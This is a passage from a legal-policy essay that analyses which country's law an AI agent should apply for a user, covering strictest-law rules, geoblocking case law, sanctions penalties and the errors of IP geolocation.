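Foreign orders to disclose data cause similar conflicts. Suppose an American court orders an Irish company to hand over a customer's emails that its AI agent can access. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries may recognise or enforce such an order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain the article, and Hogan Lovells' *EDPB clarifies assessment for disclosing EU data to foreign authorities* describes a four-step assessment companies must make before answering a request.

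Article 48 doesn't prohibit every disclosure, because a company can sometimes rely on another ground in the GDPR. If it has no such ground and an American court orders disclosure, it can't obey both American and EU law. The company risks being held in contempt of court if it refuses, or a European fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it complies. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign ban on disclosure doesn't remove an American court's power to order it.

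In all these cases the agent needs a rule for deciding which law to break. The strictest-law view doesn't include one, so someone still has to decide whose law should prevail in the cases where the stakes are highest.

### Shrinking permissions

Even when the laws impose no conflicting duties, an agent that obeys all of them can do less as their number grows. If each of 50 laws independently forbids an act with probability 2%, the chance that all 50 allow it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The agent would therefore refuse nearly two thirds of what its principal asked, compared with 2% if it followed only one of the laws.

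Countries copy each other's statutes and sign the same treaties, and many inherited English common law, so an act forbidden in one country is more likely to be forbidden in others. The share of acts that all 50 laws permit is therefore probably well above the 36% expected if the laws were independent. If the laws always agreed, it would be 98%.

The average also doesn't show which acts the agent has to refuse. Suppose no country forbids 95% of requests, such as booking a table, and each country's law has a 40% chance of forbidding any given request in the remaining 5%. Each law still forbids 2% of requests on average. The agent can now carry out 95% of requests, but it will refuse almost all the rest, although about 30 of the 50 countries allow each of them. So the rule may restrict everyday shopping very little while making an agent useless for anything on which countries seriously disagree,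 such as gambling or abortion.

### Hyperregulation

An agent that tries to obey every law that might apply faces what Svantesson calls hyperregulation, where there is more law than anyone can fully obey and a real risk that someone will enforce some of it. The volume of law is less of an obstacle for an AI agent, which can find and read far more of it than a person can, but the agent still can't comply with both laws when one requires what the other forbids.

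Duties can also become unmanageable even when they don't contradict each other. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk AI systems to appoint a representative in the EU. A company can probably afford one representative, but Svantesson warns that imposing a similar requirement on all online traders in every market would threaten e-commerce as we know it.

Svantesson argues that the internet works despite all these laws because states don't apply them as widely as they could and have trouble enforcing them abroad. He thinks the second reason matters considerably more. An agent that obeyed the strictest law would remove that obstacle to enforcement, because it would comply with foreign laws that nobody could have enforced against its principal.

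### The most restrictive state sets the rule

If an agent obeys every law that might apply, the country with the most restrictive law on a subject decides what the agent may do for everyone. Article 38 of Hong Kong's national security law covers offences that people who aren't permanent residents commit outside Hong Kong, so as written it applies to everyone in the world. An agent that accepted that scope would refuse to help a student in London write a pamphlet calling for Hong Kong's independence.

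Svantesson worries about a milder form of this problem, in which Chinese orders to block future posts silence critics in other countries before anyone hears them. Someone has to issue such an order, though, and a platform can refuse to comply or appeal. An agent that obeys the strictest law that might apply would refuse to write the post even without an order.

Building AI systems to follow the law raises a related worry in authoritarian countries. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues that agents should refuse to break the law for their principals, especially when they do government work. It warns that "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the principal, could make a government much more prone to tyranny. But this safeguard works only if the law forbids the harmful orders. A dictator who controls the legislature can make almost any order lawful, and an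 agent that rigorously follows the law won't quietly delay or leak the order, as a human official might.

The article argues partly from the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws. That argument doesn't cover a dictatorship's laws, and it is weak when an agent applies a democracy's laws to foreigners who can't vote there. The strictest-law rule would also make agents in democracies follow a dictatorship's prohibitions.

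### Two narrower versions

Defenders could limit the rule to grave or irreversible acts, such as deleting an archive or transferring someone's life savings. For such acts, a mistake is much worse than a delay. The rule would also add few restrictions, because most countries already forbid the same serious wrongs, such as theft and fraud. *Law-Following AI* similarly gives obeying foundational laws, such as the central parts of criminal law, much higher priority than obeying niche ones, and it would let agents take some legal risk.

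This version works well for deletions and transfers, but people also disagree about which acts are grave. Texas treats prescribing abortion pills as a grave wrong, while New York treats it as ordinary health care. Refusing the pills can also have irreversible consequences for a pregnant patient.

Another option is to apply the rule only to a list of recognised legal systems, such as those of countries with free elections and independent courts. This would exclude Hong Kong's security law, and a fixed list would make the agent easier to test. But an excluded country could still enforce its laws against a deployer's staff there.

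Both versions give the agent more freedom and make it harder for one state to set the rules for everyone, but they don't help much when duties conflict. Any plausible list would include both the United States and the EU, and cutting off a bank's phones or disclosing private emails could easily count as grave.

### Over-compliance and under-compliance

Nobody has to adopt this rule, so its effect depends partly on how deployers respond to unclear law. In a model Richard Craswell and John Calfee published in 1986, legal uncertainty can make people either too careful or not careful enough.

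A company decides how much to spend on care, x. It doesn't know exactly what standard a court will apply, so it faces a probability p(x) of being liable, which falls as it spends more. If the penalty is D, the company minimises

x + p(x)D.

Uncertainty about the law encourages the company to do more than the law requires, because extra care lowers its chance of liability. It also has the opposite effect, because the company might escape liability despite taking too little care.

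Suppose a deployer is deciding how much to spend on legal checks for its agent. It will pay a €150,000 fine if it spends less than a court later says it should have. The court's required amount is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, and the average is €100,000 however wide the range is.

| Spending the court might require | Cut in the expected fine for each extra €1,000 spent within the range | Cheapest budget |
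|---|---|---|
| exactly €100,000 | no range | €100,000 |
| €80,000 to €120,000 | €3,750 | €120,000 |
| €0 to €200,000 | €750 | €0 |

With a narrow range, each extra €1,000 cuts the chance of a fine by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth more than €1,000 to the deployer, so it spends up to the top of the range and over-complies. With the wide range, the same €1,000 cuts the chance by only half a percentage point, so the deployer does better to spend nothing and accept the fine. Real responses would be less extreme, because standards near the middle of the range are usually more likely than those at the ends.

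The size of the penalty matters as well. If the fine were €1 million, the deployer would spend €200,000 even with the wide range.

This helps explain how companies respond to sanctions. Telekom faced a German fine of up to €500,000 for breaking the blocking statute, while half of its group's turnover depended on the United States. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court says it has documented European service providers that over-complied with the American sanctions. The coalition is campaigning for EU action and its letter gives no details, but over-compliance is what the model predicts when penalties are very large. Companies may treat whichever law carries the heaviest penalty as the strictest one.

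For most things an agent does, the penalties are smaller and the law may be much less clear, so under-compliance is the more likely problem. Telling deployers to obey every law that might apply could make under-compliance worse, because deployers may remove the limit altogether if the agent refuses too many ordinary requests.

### The travelling user

Under the strictest-law view, the agent doesn't buy the contract for the Nevada resident in London. The exchange would need permission from both Nevada and Britain, and if it lacks either, the agent can't make the purchase. No law requires her to bet, so the laws don't impose conflicting duties. The agent also doesn't have to predict what the US Supreme Court will do about sports contracts, because the British requirement would remain even if federal law displaced every state's gambling rules.

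Like an agent that applied Nevada's rules everywhere, an agent that obeyed the strictest law that might apply couldn't place her bet with a licensed London bookmaker, although she could legally walk in and place it herself. If the deployer were based in Indonesia, which bans gambling, the agent could never place a bet for anyone.

Limiting the rule to grave or irreversible acts would avoid these results, since a small bet on a football match is not grave. But then the rule would no longer cover her purchase, and the agent would need another way to decide whether it was legal.

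## Applying different rules by user location

An AI agent that obeys the strictest law treats one country's ban as a ban everywhere. Its deployer could instead have it apply British rules to users in Britain and Nevada rules to users in Nevada. Many websites already do this through geoblocking, which means refusing or changing a service based on the user's apparent location.

The best reason to copy them is that each state's rule then applies only within that state. If 50 countries have independent laws that each forbid 2% of requests, an agent that applies each law only to users in that country refuses 2% of their requests, while an agent that applies all 50 laws to everyone refuses nearly two thirds. The first agent would still enforce Hong Kong's security law against users in Hong Kong, but it could help the student in London with the pamphlet.

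Rules that depend only on the user's current location are also easier to test. Covering the American states takes 50 sets of rules. If the rules also depended on the user's home state and the counterparty's location, there would be 125,000 combinations.

EU judges accepted location-based rules for search results in *Google v CNIL*, and they went further this year in a case about Anne Frank's diary. Parts of her manuscripts are under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but in the public domain in Belgium and some other countries. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation and two partners put a scholarly edition online for free and blocked visitors from countries where the copyright still applied. The fund that owns the copyright sued because Dutch readers could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer somewhere else.

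In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishers who block Dutch users aren't making the work available to the Dutch public if the block is "state of the art", even though a VPN can defeat it. Otherwise, Dutch copyright would control what Belgians could read. The court accepted that a password system might protect the fund better, but Belgian readers would then lose their free access. The Dutch Supreme Court still has to decide whether this block is good enough.

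So a deployer may not need to be certain where its users are, at least under EU copyright law. But what counts as state of the art will change as the technology improves, and other areas of law are stricter.

### How a service infers location

Every device on the internet communicates through an IP address, a number other computers use to send replies. Registries assign blocks of these numbers to internet providers and other organisations. Database companies combine the registries' records with network measurements to estimate where each address is used. The estimate is for the point where a connection joins the wider internet, which may be far from the user.

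A phone can locate itself much more precisely by timing signals from satellites, or by comparing nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts with a map of known ones. The app has to rely on the phone to report its location correctly, and the user usually has to give permission.

In payment and account records, the first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and the billing address is where the customer told the bank to send letters, so neither necessarily shows where the user is. A delivery address at least gives the place where goods will arrive.

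The service can also ask the user. The answer is the easiest signal to fake, but it can capture facts that no sensor measures, such as where someone habitually lives.

For the Nevada resident in London, these signals would disagree:

| Signal | What it measures | What it would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| IP address the exchange sees | Where the agent's browser connects | Virginia |
| IP address of her phone | Where the phone's traffic joins the internet | London on hotel Wi-Fi, often the United States when roaming |
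| Phone's own positioning | Where the phone is | London |
| Card and billing address | The issuing bank and the address it holds | United States, Nevada |
| Her own declaration | What she chooses to answer | Nevada or London, depending on the question |

### The Yahoo case

The first major test of geoblocking was in Paris in 2000. Yahoo, a Californian company, ran an auction site where some sellers offered Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such objects is an offence in France, and two French groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the Union of Jewish Students, took Yahoo to court. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to make these auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo replied that it had no technical means of doing so.

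In August the judge appointed three experts to find out whether this was true. *It is possible to censor the web*, in the Antiques Trade Gazette, names them as Ben Laurie from Britain, François Wallon from France and Vinton Cerf, an American whom the French press counted among the "founding fathers of the Internet".

The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces a panel's findings on the share of French users whom Yahoo could recognise by IP address. The French association of internet providers told the panel that 20.57% of connections went through providers whose IP addresses could not be identified as French. A survey had found that 87% of people who went online from home used one of the association's members. If no users of other providers could be identified, Yahoo could recognise 79.43% × 87%, or about 69%, of French users. The panel estimated 70%.

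Many of the failures came from multinational providers. AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia, where the company that ran its network had its headquarters. One of the geolocation products the panel examined could not place them in France.

Laurie and Wallon suggested asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. They estimated that combining address checks with these declarations would identify close to 90% of French users. About two thirds of the people with ambiguous addresses would have to tell the truth to raise the share from 70% to 90%.

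Cerf disagreed with this part. He wrote that users could lie, that many would see the question as an invasion of privacy, and that Yahoo would have to ask every user in the world to find the French ones. Yahoo could store each answer in a cookie, a small file on the user's computer, but many people delete cookies. The judge was not persuaded, because Cerf had accepted the report's estimates at the hearing.

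The panel also switched between referring to French nationals and to people in France, and the judge treated a declaration of nationality as, in effect, a declaration of location. But a French student in Chicago belongs only to the first group, so a deployer who writes a jurisdictional limit has to choose between nationality and location.

On 20 November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. He pointed out that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it must have had some way of recognising them. He also told the company to check buyers' delivery addresses, since it could stop a delivery to France even if it had misjudged where the buyer was browsing. An AI agent that shops for someone can also check the delivery address.

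In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, rather than only for French users, and denied that the French order was the reason. It also asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable. According to the case archive of EFF, a digital rights group, a federal trial court sided with Yahoo in November 2001, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2004 because the trial court lacked jurisdiction over the French groups. A larger Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the case in 2006 without settling whether Yahoo had to obey the order. A company that finds it cheaper to drop a product than to sort its users by location will spread one country's rule to everyone, which geoblocking is meant to prevent.

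European judges now trust users' declarations less than Laurie and Wallon did. The Anne Frank website asks visitors who get past its block to confirm that they are in a country where the work is free to read. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this confirmation isn't an "effective" measure because it depends entirely on the user's honesty, so the publishers have to rely on the block.

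### Gambling and sanctions

Licensed online gambling in the United States has some of the strictest location checks of any consumer business. A 2006 federal statute on internet gambling exempts bets that begin and end within one state, but only if the state's rules require location checks reasonably designed to block people outside it. Operators therefore need to be able to locate their customers to qualify for the exemption.

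Many regulators draw on GLI-33, a technical standard for betting systems published by the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. It requires the operator to check a customer's location before the first bet of a session and again before any bet placed more than 30 minutes after the last check. The system calculates the customer's position and a margin of error around it, and rejects the bet if any of that area falls outside the state. This can happen to a customer who is inside the state but close to the border. Operators mostly use Wi-Fi, phone masts and satellite positioning. An IP address alone is not enough, and the software also checks for VPNs and programs that fake a position.

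American sanctions officials also expect companies to know where their customers are, but they have mostly made this clear through penalties. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, can fine a company that didn't know it was dealing with someone in a sanctioned place. A company with a state-of-the-art block can therefore still be fined, though OFAC does reduce penalties for companies with good controls.

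BitPay, an Atlanta company, processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants. It checked that the merchants weren't in sanctioned places but didn't check where their customers were. Between 2013 and 2018 it handled 2,102 payments, worth about $129,000, from buyers who appeared to be in Iran, Cuba, Crimea and other sanctioned places. BitPay had some of these buyers' postal addresses and, from late 2017, their IP addresses. It settled in 2021 for $507,375.

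Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, checked its customers' locations only when they opened an account, so people who had signed up elsewhere could trade from Iran. OFAC counted 826 such transactions between 2015 and 2019, worth about $1.7 million. In 2022 Kraken agreed to pay about $362,000 and to spend another $100,000 on better controls.

BitPay's case shows why deployers should check more than their own customers, since an agent also deals with people who have no account with the deployer. Kraken's case shows that a user's address at signup is weak evidence of where she is now. Timing is even harder to handle with an AI agent, because it may act long after the user gives an instruction. A user in London may tell her agent on Monday to buy a contract when the price falls, and the agent may buy it on Thursday, when she is back in Las Vegas. Under the gambling standard, the system would check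 her location again before the purchase, and any limit that depends on the user's location should require the same check.

### Regional limits on AI services

AI developers use location more bluntly. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where people can use its services, and omits Belarus and China. The company may block or suspend an account used from anywhere not on the list. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of unsupported countries, so users have to infer from a country's absence that they can't use the service there.

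A user's current location matters even if she opened her account in a supported country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a help page current in December 2026, warns that such users may have trouble logging in while travelling. They may still see a login error after returning home, and the page suggests clearing the browser's cookies. OpenAI also blocks people who pay with a method from an unsupported country, so a user can be blocked even while in a supported country.

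Anthropic has combined several tests of location. In 2024, people could use its website only if they were physically in a supported location and, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, also had a phone number from one. A student who had just moved from Shanghai to Boston would have met the first requirement but might not have met the second.

Location checks didn't keep out companies that used a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. The stated reason is that authorities in places like China can compel such companies to share data, even if they operate through a subsidiary in a country like Singapore. An updated policy took effect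 on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it also covers entities headquartered or incorporated in an unsupported region and entities controlled by people there.

An IP address does not reveal who owns a company. Anthropic has moved towards checking documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that since April the company has asked some users for a government ID and a selfie, and that access from an unsupported region can trigger the request.

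Since 20 November, OpenAI has required platforms that give users direct access to its models to pass a review, EconoTimes reports. The platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. They matter for geoblocking because when users reach a model through another company's server, the developer sees the server's IP address, not the user's.

These policies all control who may use a model. A gambling operator also has to decide whether a particular bet is allowed, and jurisdictional limits for an agent require the same kind of decision for every type of act. An agent can't learn from a country list that a user in London may bet with a licensed bookmaker but not with an unlicensed exchange. The lists also reflect the companies' own judgments about security and legal risk, so a country's absence from a list doesn't mean using the model there is illegal.

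### When blocking is unlawful

Refusing a user because of where she is can itself break the law. The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation (2018/302) has applied since December 2018. Under Article 3, a trader may not block a customer's access to its website because of her nationality or place of residence, or redirect her to another version without her consent. The regulation's preamble treats IP addresses, delivery addresses and the country of a payment card as possible means of indirect discrimination, and these are most of the signals that geoblocking relies on.

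Article 4 bans different terms of sale in three situations. A customer in Lisbon may buy a lamp from a Berlin shop on the same terms as a Berliner if she has it delivered somewhere the shop already delivers. She may buy automated online services, such as web hosting, on the terms the seller offers locally. She may also book a hotel room or hire a car in another country at the price locals pay. Under Article 5, a trader that accepts a type of card may not refuse one because a bank in another member state issued it.

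The regulation has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover gambling, financial services, transport, healthcare or audiovisual services. Article 4's rule on online services excludes those that mainly provide copyright works, such as e-books and music, so the Anne Frank block doesn't conflict with it. Traders don't have to deliver everywhere, and they may run national websites with different prices as long as everyone can buy from each of them. A trader may also block access where EU law, or national law consistent with it, requires it, but must tell the customer why.

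A subscription to an AI agent looks like an automated online service, so a deployer that sold one in Germany but refused residents of Slovakia would probably need to point to a specific legal obstacle. The possibility that Slovak law forbids some of what the agent does is unlikely to be enough. This makes it riskier to have an agent follow the strictest law, since such an agent would refuse whenever the law is unclear. The deployer could still withhold the product from the whole EU, since the regulation only forbids treating some EU customers worse than others.

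Traders worried that having to accept foreign customers would subject them to every customer's home law. Under Article 1, merely complying with the regulation does not count as directing activities to the customer's country. The consumer rules in Rome I depend on such targeting, so they don't apply just because the Berlin shop sold a lamp to someone in Lisbon.

Competition law adds another limit, which also covers some products outside the regulation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Valve, which runs the Steam games platform, and five publishers a total of €7.8 million. The companies had agreed to block activation keys so that people couldn't buy certain games in cheaper countries, such as Czechia and Poland, and play them elsewhere. Valve argued that copyright justified the blocks, but the EU's General Court rejected that argument in 2023.

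### What the method assumes

Geoblocking works best when the service knows the user's location, nobody disputes the rule for that place, and the rule depends on where the user is. Licensed betting within one American state comes close to meeting all three conditions, but many of an AI agent's tasks do not.

Locating users more accurately doesn't resolve a dispute over which law applies to them. Kalshi can find out that a customer is in New York, but courts haven't settled whether New York's gambling law applies to Kalshi's sports contracts. Disputed borders are sometimes easier to handle. American sanctions apply to Crimea as a region, so a company can block it without deciding which country it belongs to. But an agent would still need another basis for choosing between Russian and Ukrainian law for a sale there.

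The third condition failed publicly in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A geoblock could not have enforced the order, which allowed an American in Paris to use the models but not a French engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic had no way of applying the rule at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. The government lifted the order about two weeks later, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that access would start to return on 1 July.

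Agents raise a deeper difficulty because their actions can harm people who aren't users. Geoblocking developed for activities such as reading and betting, where the law mostly concerns the user. When the Colorado company's agent deleted the Munich architects' archive, the users were in Colorado, so an agent that followed the law of the user's location would have looked up only Colorado law and ignored where the architects were. Applying the law of the affected person's location as well could fix this, but it would bring back the targeting or effects view and its long list of laws.

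Svantesson's *Nostradamus Lite* (2016) lists the growing interest in geolocation and "our overreliance on territoriality" among the trends in internet law. Better geolocation makes it easier to apply territorial rules online, but it doesn't make a person's location more relevant to a question about ownership, nationality or harm to someone abroad.

### The travelling user

Under this view, British law applies to the Nevada resident because she is in London when the agent buys. As under the targeting view, the agent should refuse the contract unless the exchange has the right British licence. It could place the same bet with a licensed London bookmaker if the bookmaker accepts customers with an American address. When she flies home, her agent switches to Nevada's rules and looks for a sportsbook licensed there.

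To reach this result, the agent has to use her phone's position. If it used its own browser's IP address, it would wrongly apply Virginia law. The exchange's geoblock would also treat her as being in Virginia unless the agent told the exchange where she is.

The deployer also has to decide whether the British entry in its table of rules should cover what the user may do or what the exchange may do, because the user may place this bet on an unlicensed exchange even though the exchange may not sell it to her. The table has no column for the exchange's location, so the agent could find a British-licensed seller in New York and never check whether New York lets the seller make the sale.

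## How location signals give the wrong legal answer

Location signals can lead an AI agent to the wrong law in four ways. A signal can give the wrong location for the user. It can give the right location when the law depends on something else, such as where she lives. It can correctly place her in territory that two states claim. Or it can show where the agent's computer is when the law depends on where the user is.

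### Users in the wrong place

IP address databases usually get the country right. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four major databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Some observations came from measurement devices with operator-reported coordinates, and the rest came from internet speed tests at schools. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time.

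The databases are much worse at finding people within a country, especially on phones. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Las Vegas is less than 100 km from both California and Arizona, so a typical mobile error could lead an agent to apply another state's gambling law to someone there. Errors also varied by continent, exceeding 100 km for 66–72% of observations in Africa, compared with 9–20% in Europe.

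The country-level figure is probably too optimistic for everyday traffic, because the researchers left out addresses that appeared in more than one place. They did this to exclude VPNs and networks where many customers share an address, but real users connect through both. The errors also cluster. Two of the databases placed 167 observations from schools in Fiji, all on satellite connections, in the United States. An agent relying on either database would have applied American law to those schools every time, however accurate the database was on average.

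*Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined addresses that had already produced anomalies and corrected the locations of several thousand. About 30% of those corrections changed the country. Because these addresses were suspicious to begin with, the share doesn't show how often databases are wrong overall.

American gambling and age-check laws vary by state, and a user's state is harder to identify than their country. MaxMind, maker of one of the four databases, says in *IP geolocation accuracy* that such data typically gives the right state or province 55% to 80% of the time, depending on the country, and the right city 20% to 75%.

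Much of the error comes from how networks carry traffic. A mobile operator connects many customers to the internet through a few gateways, so a customer's IP address may show the gateway's location instead of the customer's. Satellite services do this over even longer distances. Starlink serves more than 174 countries and territories through about 65 publicly known connection points, and it publishes a list that assigns each block of addresses to a city. *StarLoc* (Singla, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) studied this list for IPv6, the newer address system. Outside the United States, Canada and Australia, the list included only one city for 213 of 221 countries and territories. It included five for Brazil and four for India, although both are federations whose states make some of their own laws. Starlink also moved blocks of IPv6 addresses from one country to another 50 times between January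 2024 and October 2026, so a customer who stayed at home could appear to have changed countries.

Privacy relays deliberately obscure a user's location by passing their traffic through an intermediate computer. Apple's relay lets users reveal only their country and time zone, which is enough to apply a rule for France but not one for Nevada.

A geolocation database can also return exact coordinates when its data identifies only the country. In 2002 MaxMind needed coordinates for IP addresses that it could place only somewhere in the United States. It chose 38°N, 97°W, a rounded point near the middle of the country, which fell in the front yard of a farmhouse in Potwin, Kansas. By 2016 more than 600 million addresses pointed there. Journalist Kashmir Hill's article about the farm, reprinted in The Week as *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, describes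 how FBI agents, tax collectors and ambulance crews had turned up looking for people who had never been there, and how the sheriff had put up a sign telling visitors to stay away.

MaxMind's co-founder said the company had never claimed to locate households. It moved the default point to the middle of a lake, but the residents' lawyer said the visits continued months later, according to Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*.

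The country was right for these addresses, but an agent that took the coordinates literally would have applied Kansas law to millions of Americans with no connection to Kansas. MaxMind now leaves out the city and other details when it can't determine them, according to its *Geolocation accuracy* page. A deployer therefore has to decide what its agent should do when the state is missing. MaxMind also gives a radius within which the address probably lies, but Nabi and colleagues found that 51% of the true positions they checked were outside it.

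In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked IP addresses in Mississippi, where a new law required it to check every user's age or face penalties of up to $10,000 per user. Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) said the block would last while courts considered the law. Some people outside Mississippi also lost access because their mobile operators routed traffic through servers in the state, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Bluesky Blocks Mississippi Over Age Verification Law*.

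A church in Shreveport, Louisiana, had the same trouble on a fixed line. A volunteer wrote in *Problems accessing Bluesky social media in Shreveport with Comcast* (All-Souls-IT-Support, 2025) that the church's IP address appeared to be in Bentonia, Mississippi, more than 300 km away. An employee of Comcast, the internet provider, replied that other companies decide where its IP addresses appear to be, and that the volunteer should contact them.

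A user inside Mississippi told the Mississippi Free Press that she could still open Bluesky on mobile data. The block ended on 8 December, when Bluesky began admitting adults who verified their age.

### How many blocks are mistakes

Mississippi has a little under 1% of the American population. Blocking such a small group produces many mistakes even if the location check is good. Suppose a site has a million sessions, 1% of them from a restricted place, and the check detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It flags 9,500 sessions correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about a third of the flagged sessions are mistakes.

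- Restricted sessions blocked: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Restricted sessions that get through: 10,000 − 9,500 = 500
- Other sessions blocked by mistake: 990,000 × 0.005 = 4,950
- Share of blocks that are mistakes: 4,950 / (9,500 + 4,950) ≈ 34%

So about a third of the blocked sessions should have gone through. The false-alarm rate is only 0.5%, but it applies to a group 99 times as large as the restricted one. To cut mistakes to 5% of blocked sessions, the site would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%.

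A 95% detection rate is optimistic for a site that identifies American states by IP address alone. Suppose instead that the database gives the right state 80% or 55% of the time, the two ends of MaxMind's range, and that its errors are spread evenly over the other 49 states.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Restricted sessions that get through | Sessions blocked by mistake | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
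|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 500 | 4,950 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.41% | 2,000 | about 4,040 | 34% |
| 55% | 0.92% | 4,500 | about 9,090 | 62% |

Real errors are not spread evenly. Someone in Louisiana is much more likely than someone in Alaska to appear to be in Mississippi.

Wrongly blocking a user and wrongly admitting one also have different consequences. Losing access to a social network for a few days is annoying, but a bookmaker that takes bets from a state where it has no licence may be committing a crime. An AI agent breaks the rule when its own location check wrongly lets a session through.

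### Virtual private networks and age checks

People use VPNs for work and privacy as well as to get around blocks. Svantesson predicted in 2016 that the use of geolocation would keep growing, and circumvention with it. The Mississippi Free Press interviewed six Mississippi users, four of whom had used a VPN to reach Bluesky.

Lawmakers have mostly not let a VPN change which law applies. In 2026 Utah amended its age-check law for adult sites so that anyone physically in Utah counts as visiting from there, even if a VPN shows another location. The amendment also forbids these sites to explain how to use a VPN to avoid the check. A Wisconsin bill would have required adult sites to block VPN users, but legislators removed that requirement. In the United Kingdom, services' duties to users under the Online Safety Act depend on whether the user is in the country. Using a VPN is legal there, but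 Ofcom tells services not to encourage children to use one to avoid age checks.

Utah's rule demands more of websites than EU copyright law did of the publishers of Anne Frank's manuscripts, who only needed a state-of-the-art geo-block. A VPN's address doesn't show whether the user is in Utah, so a site must check the age of every VPN user in the world, turn them all away, or risk a penalty. The first two options extend Utah's rule to people elsewhere, such as an adult in Ohio who uses a VPN for privacy.

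### When the law depends on something else

In December 2018 the workplace messaging company Slack updated its system for complying with American sanctions and closed the accounts of people who had once been in a sanctioned country. SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018) described users in Finland, Canada and the United States, some with hardly any remaining ties to Iran. One said she had lost her account because of a legal visit to Cuba many years earlier. 9to5Mac reported that a PhD student in Canada asked whether Slack was closing the accounts of people "ethnically associated with Iran", and how it knew his ethnicity.

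Slack wrote in *An apology and an update* (2018) that it held no information on users' nationality or ethnicity and had relied mainly on IP addresses to decide which accounts to close. The addresses may well have shown correctly where these people had been. But the American sanctions on Iran broadly restrict services to Iran and to people who ordinarily live there, and someone who visits her parents in Tehran doesn't become a resident. Slack restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake. The Associated Press reported that the company would not say how many users it had affected.

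Slack then announced that it would block people only while they were in a sanctioned country. This is a better approximation, but it would still admit someone who lives in Tehran but is spending a week in Istanbul. The sanctions on Cuba are even harder to apply by location, because they can also cover Cuban citizens abroad who haven't settled permanently in another country. A Cuban at a conference in Madrid has a Spanish IP address, but American law may still restrict what a company can do for her.

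It is easy to misjudge which fact a law depends on. Since December 2025 Australia has required certain social media platforms to keep children under 16 who ordinarily live in Australia from having accounts. *Where are you?*, published by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, treats this as a question about whether the user is inside Australia's borders. But the law covers a girl from Perth on holiday in Bali and not a Canadian girl visiting Sydney, so even a perfectly accurate satellite position would give the wrong answer for both.

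If the governing law depends on where damage occurs, the agent may not be able to identify that place from any device's location. The Munich architects kept their archive in Frankfurt, so the server's address happened to point to German law. If they had stored it in Dublin, the address would have pointed to Irish law, and lawyers could have argued about whether damage to data occurs where the server is or where the owner works.

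### Disputed territory

An agent could know a customer's exact location in Simferopol, the capital of Crimea, and still not know which state's law applies to her. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russian courts and police operate there. Ukraine regards its own law as still in force there, and the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's borders in 2014 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

Sanctions avoid this dispute by naming Crimea itself. Slack's planned blocks in 2018 did the same, covering Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, according to Gizmodo. But country-level location data, the most reliable kind, can't separate Crimea from the rest of Ukraine, or from Russia if the database assigns it there. A company that has to block Crimea must therefore use regional data, which is much less accurate.

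Some of these boundaries can also move. In 2022 the EU restricted trade with more occupied parts of Ukraine, which it defined as the areas of certain regions that the Ukrainian government didn't control. An agent applying that rule would have to know where the front line was on the day it acted, which IP databases don't record.

Map services show different borders to different people, so they don't settle the question either. In 2019 Apple Maps began showing Crimea as Russian territory to users in Russia. Google Maps has drawn Crimea's border differently for viewers in Russia and Ukraine, and has shown all of Kashmir as Indian to viewers in India. Both companies were responding to local laws about maps.

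If an agent looks up which country Simferopol is in, the answer may depend on where its browser appears to be. Suppose a shop tells its agent to accept orders from anywhere in Ukraine. The agent might accept an order from Simferopol if its browser appeared to be in Kyiv, but refuse the same order if the browser appeared to be in Moscow.

### The agent's own address

When the Nevada resident in London tells her agent to buy the football contract, the order location that the exchange detects depends on how the deployer built the agent.

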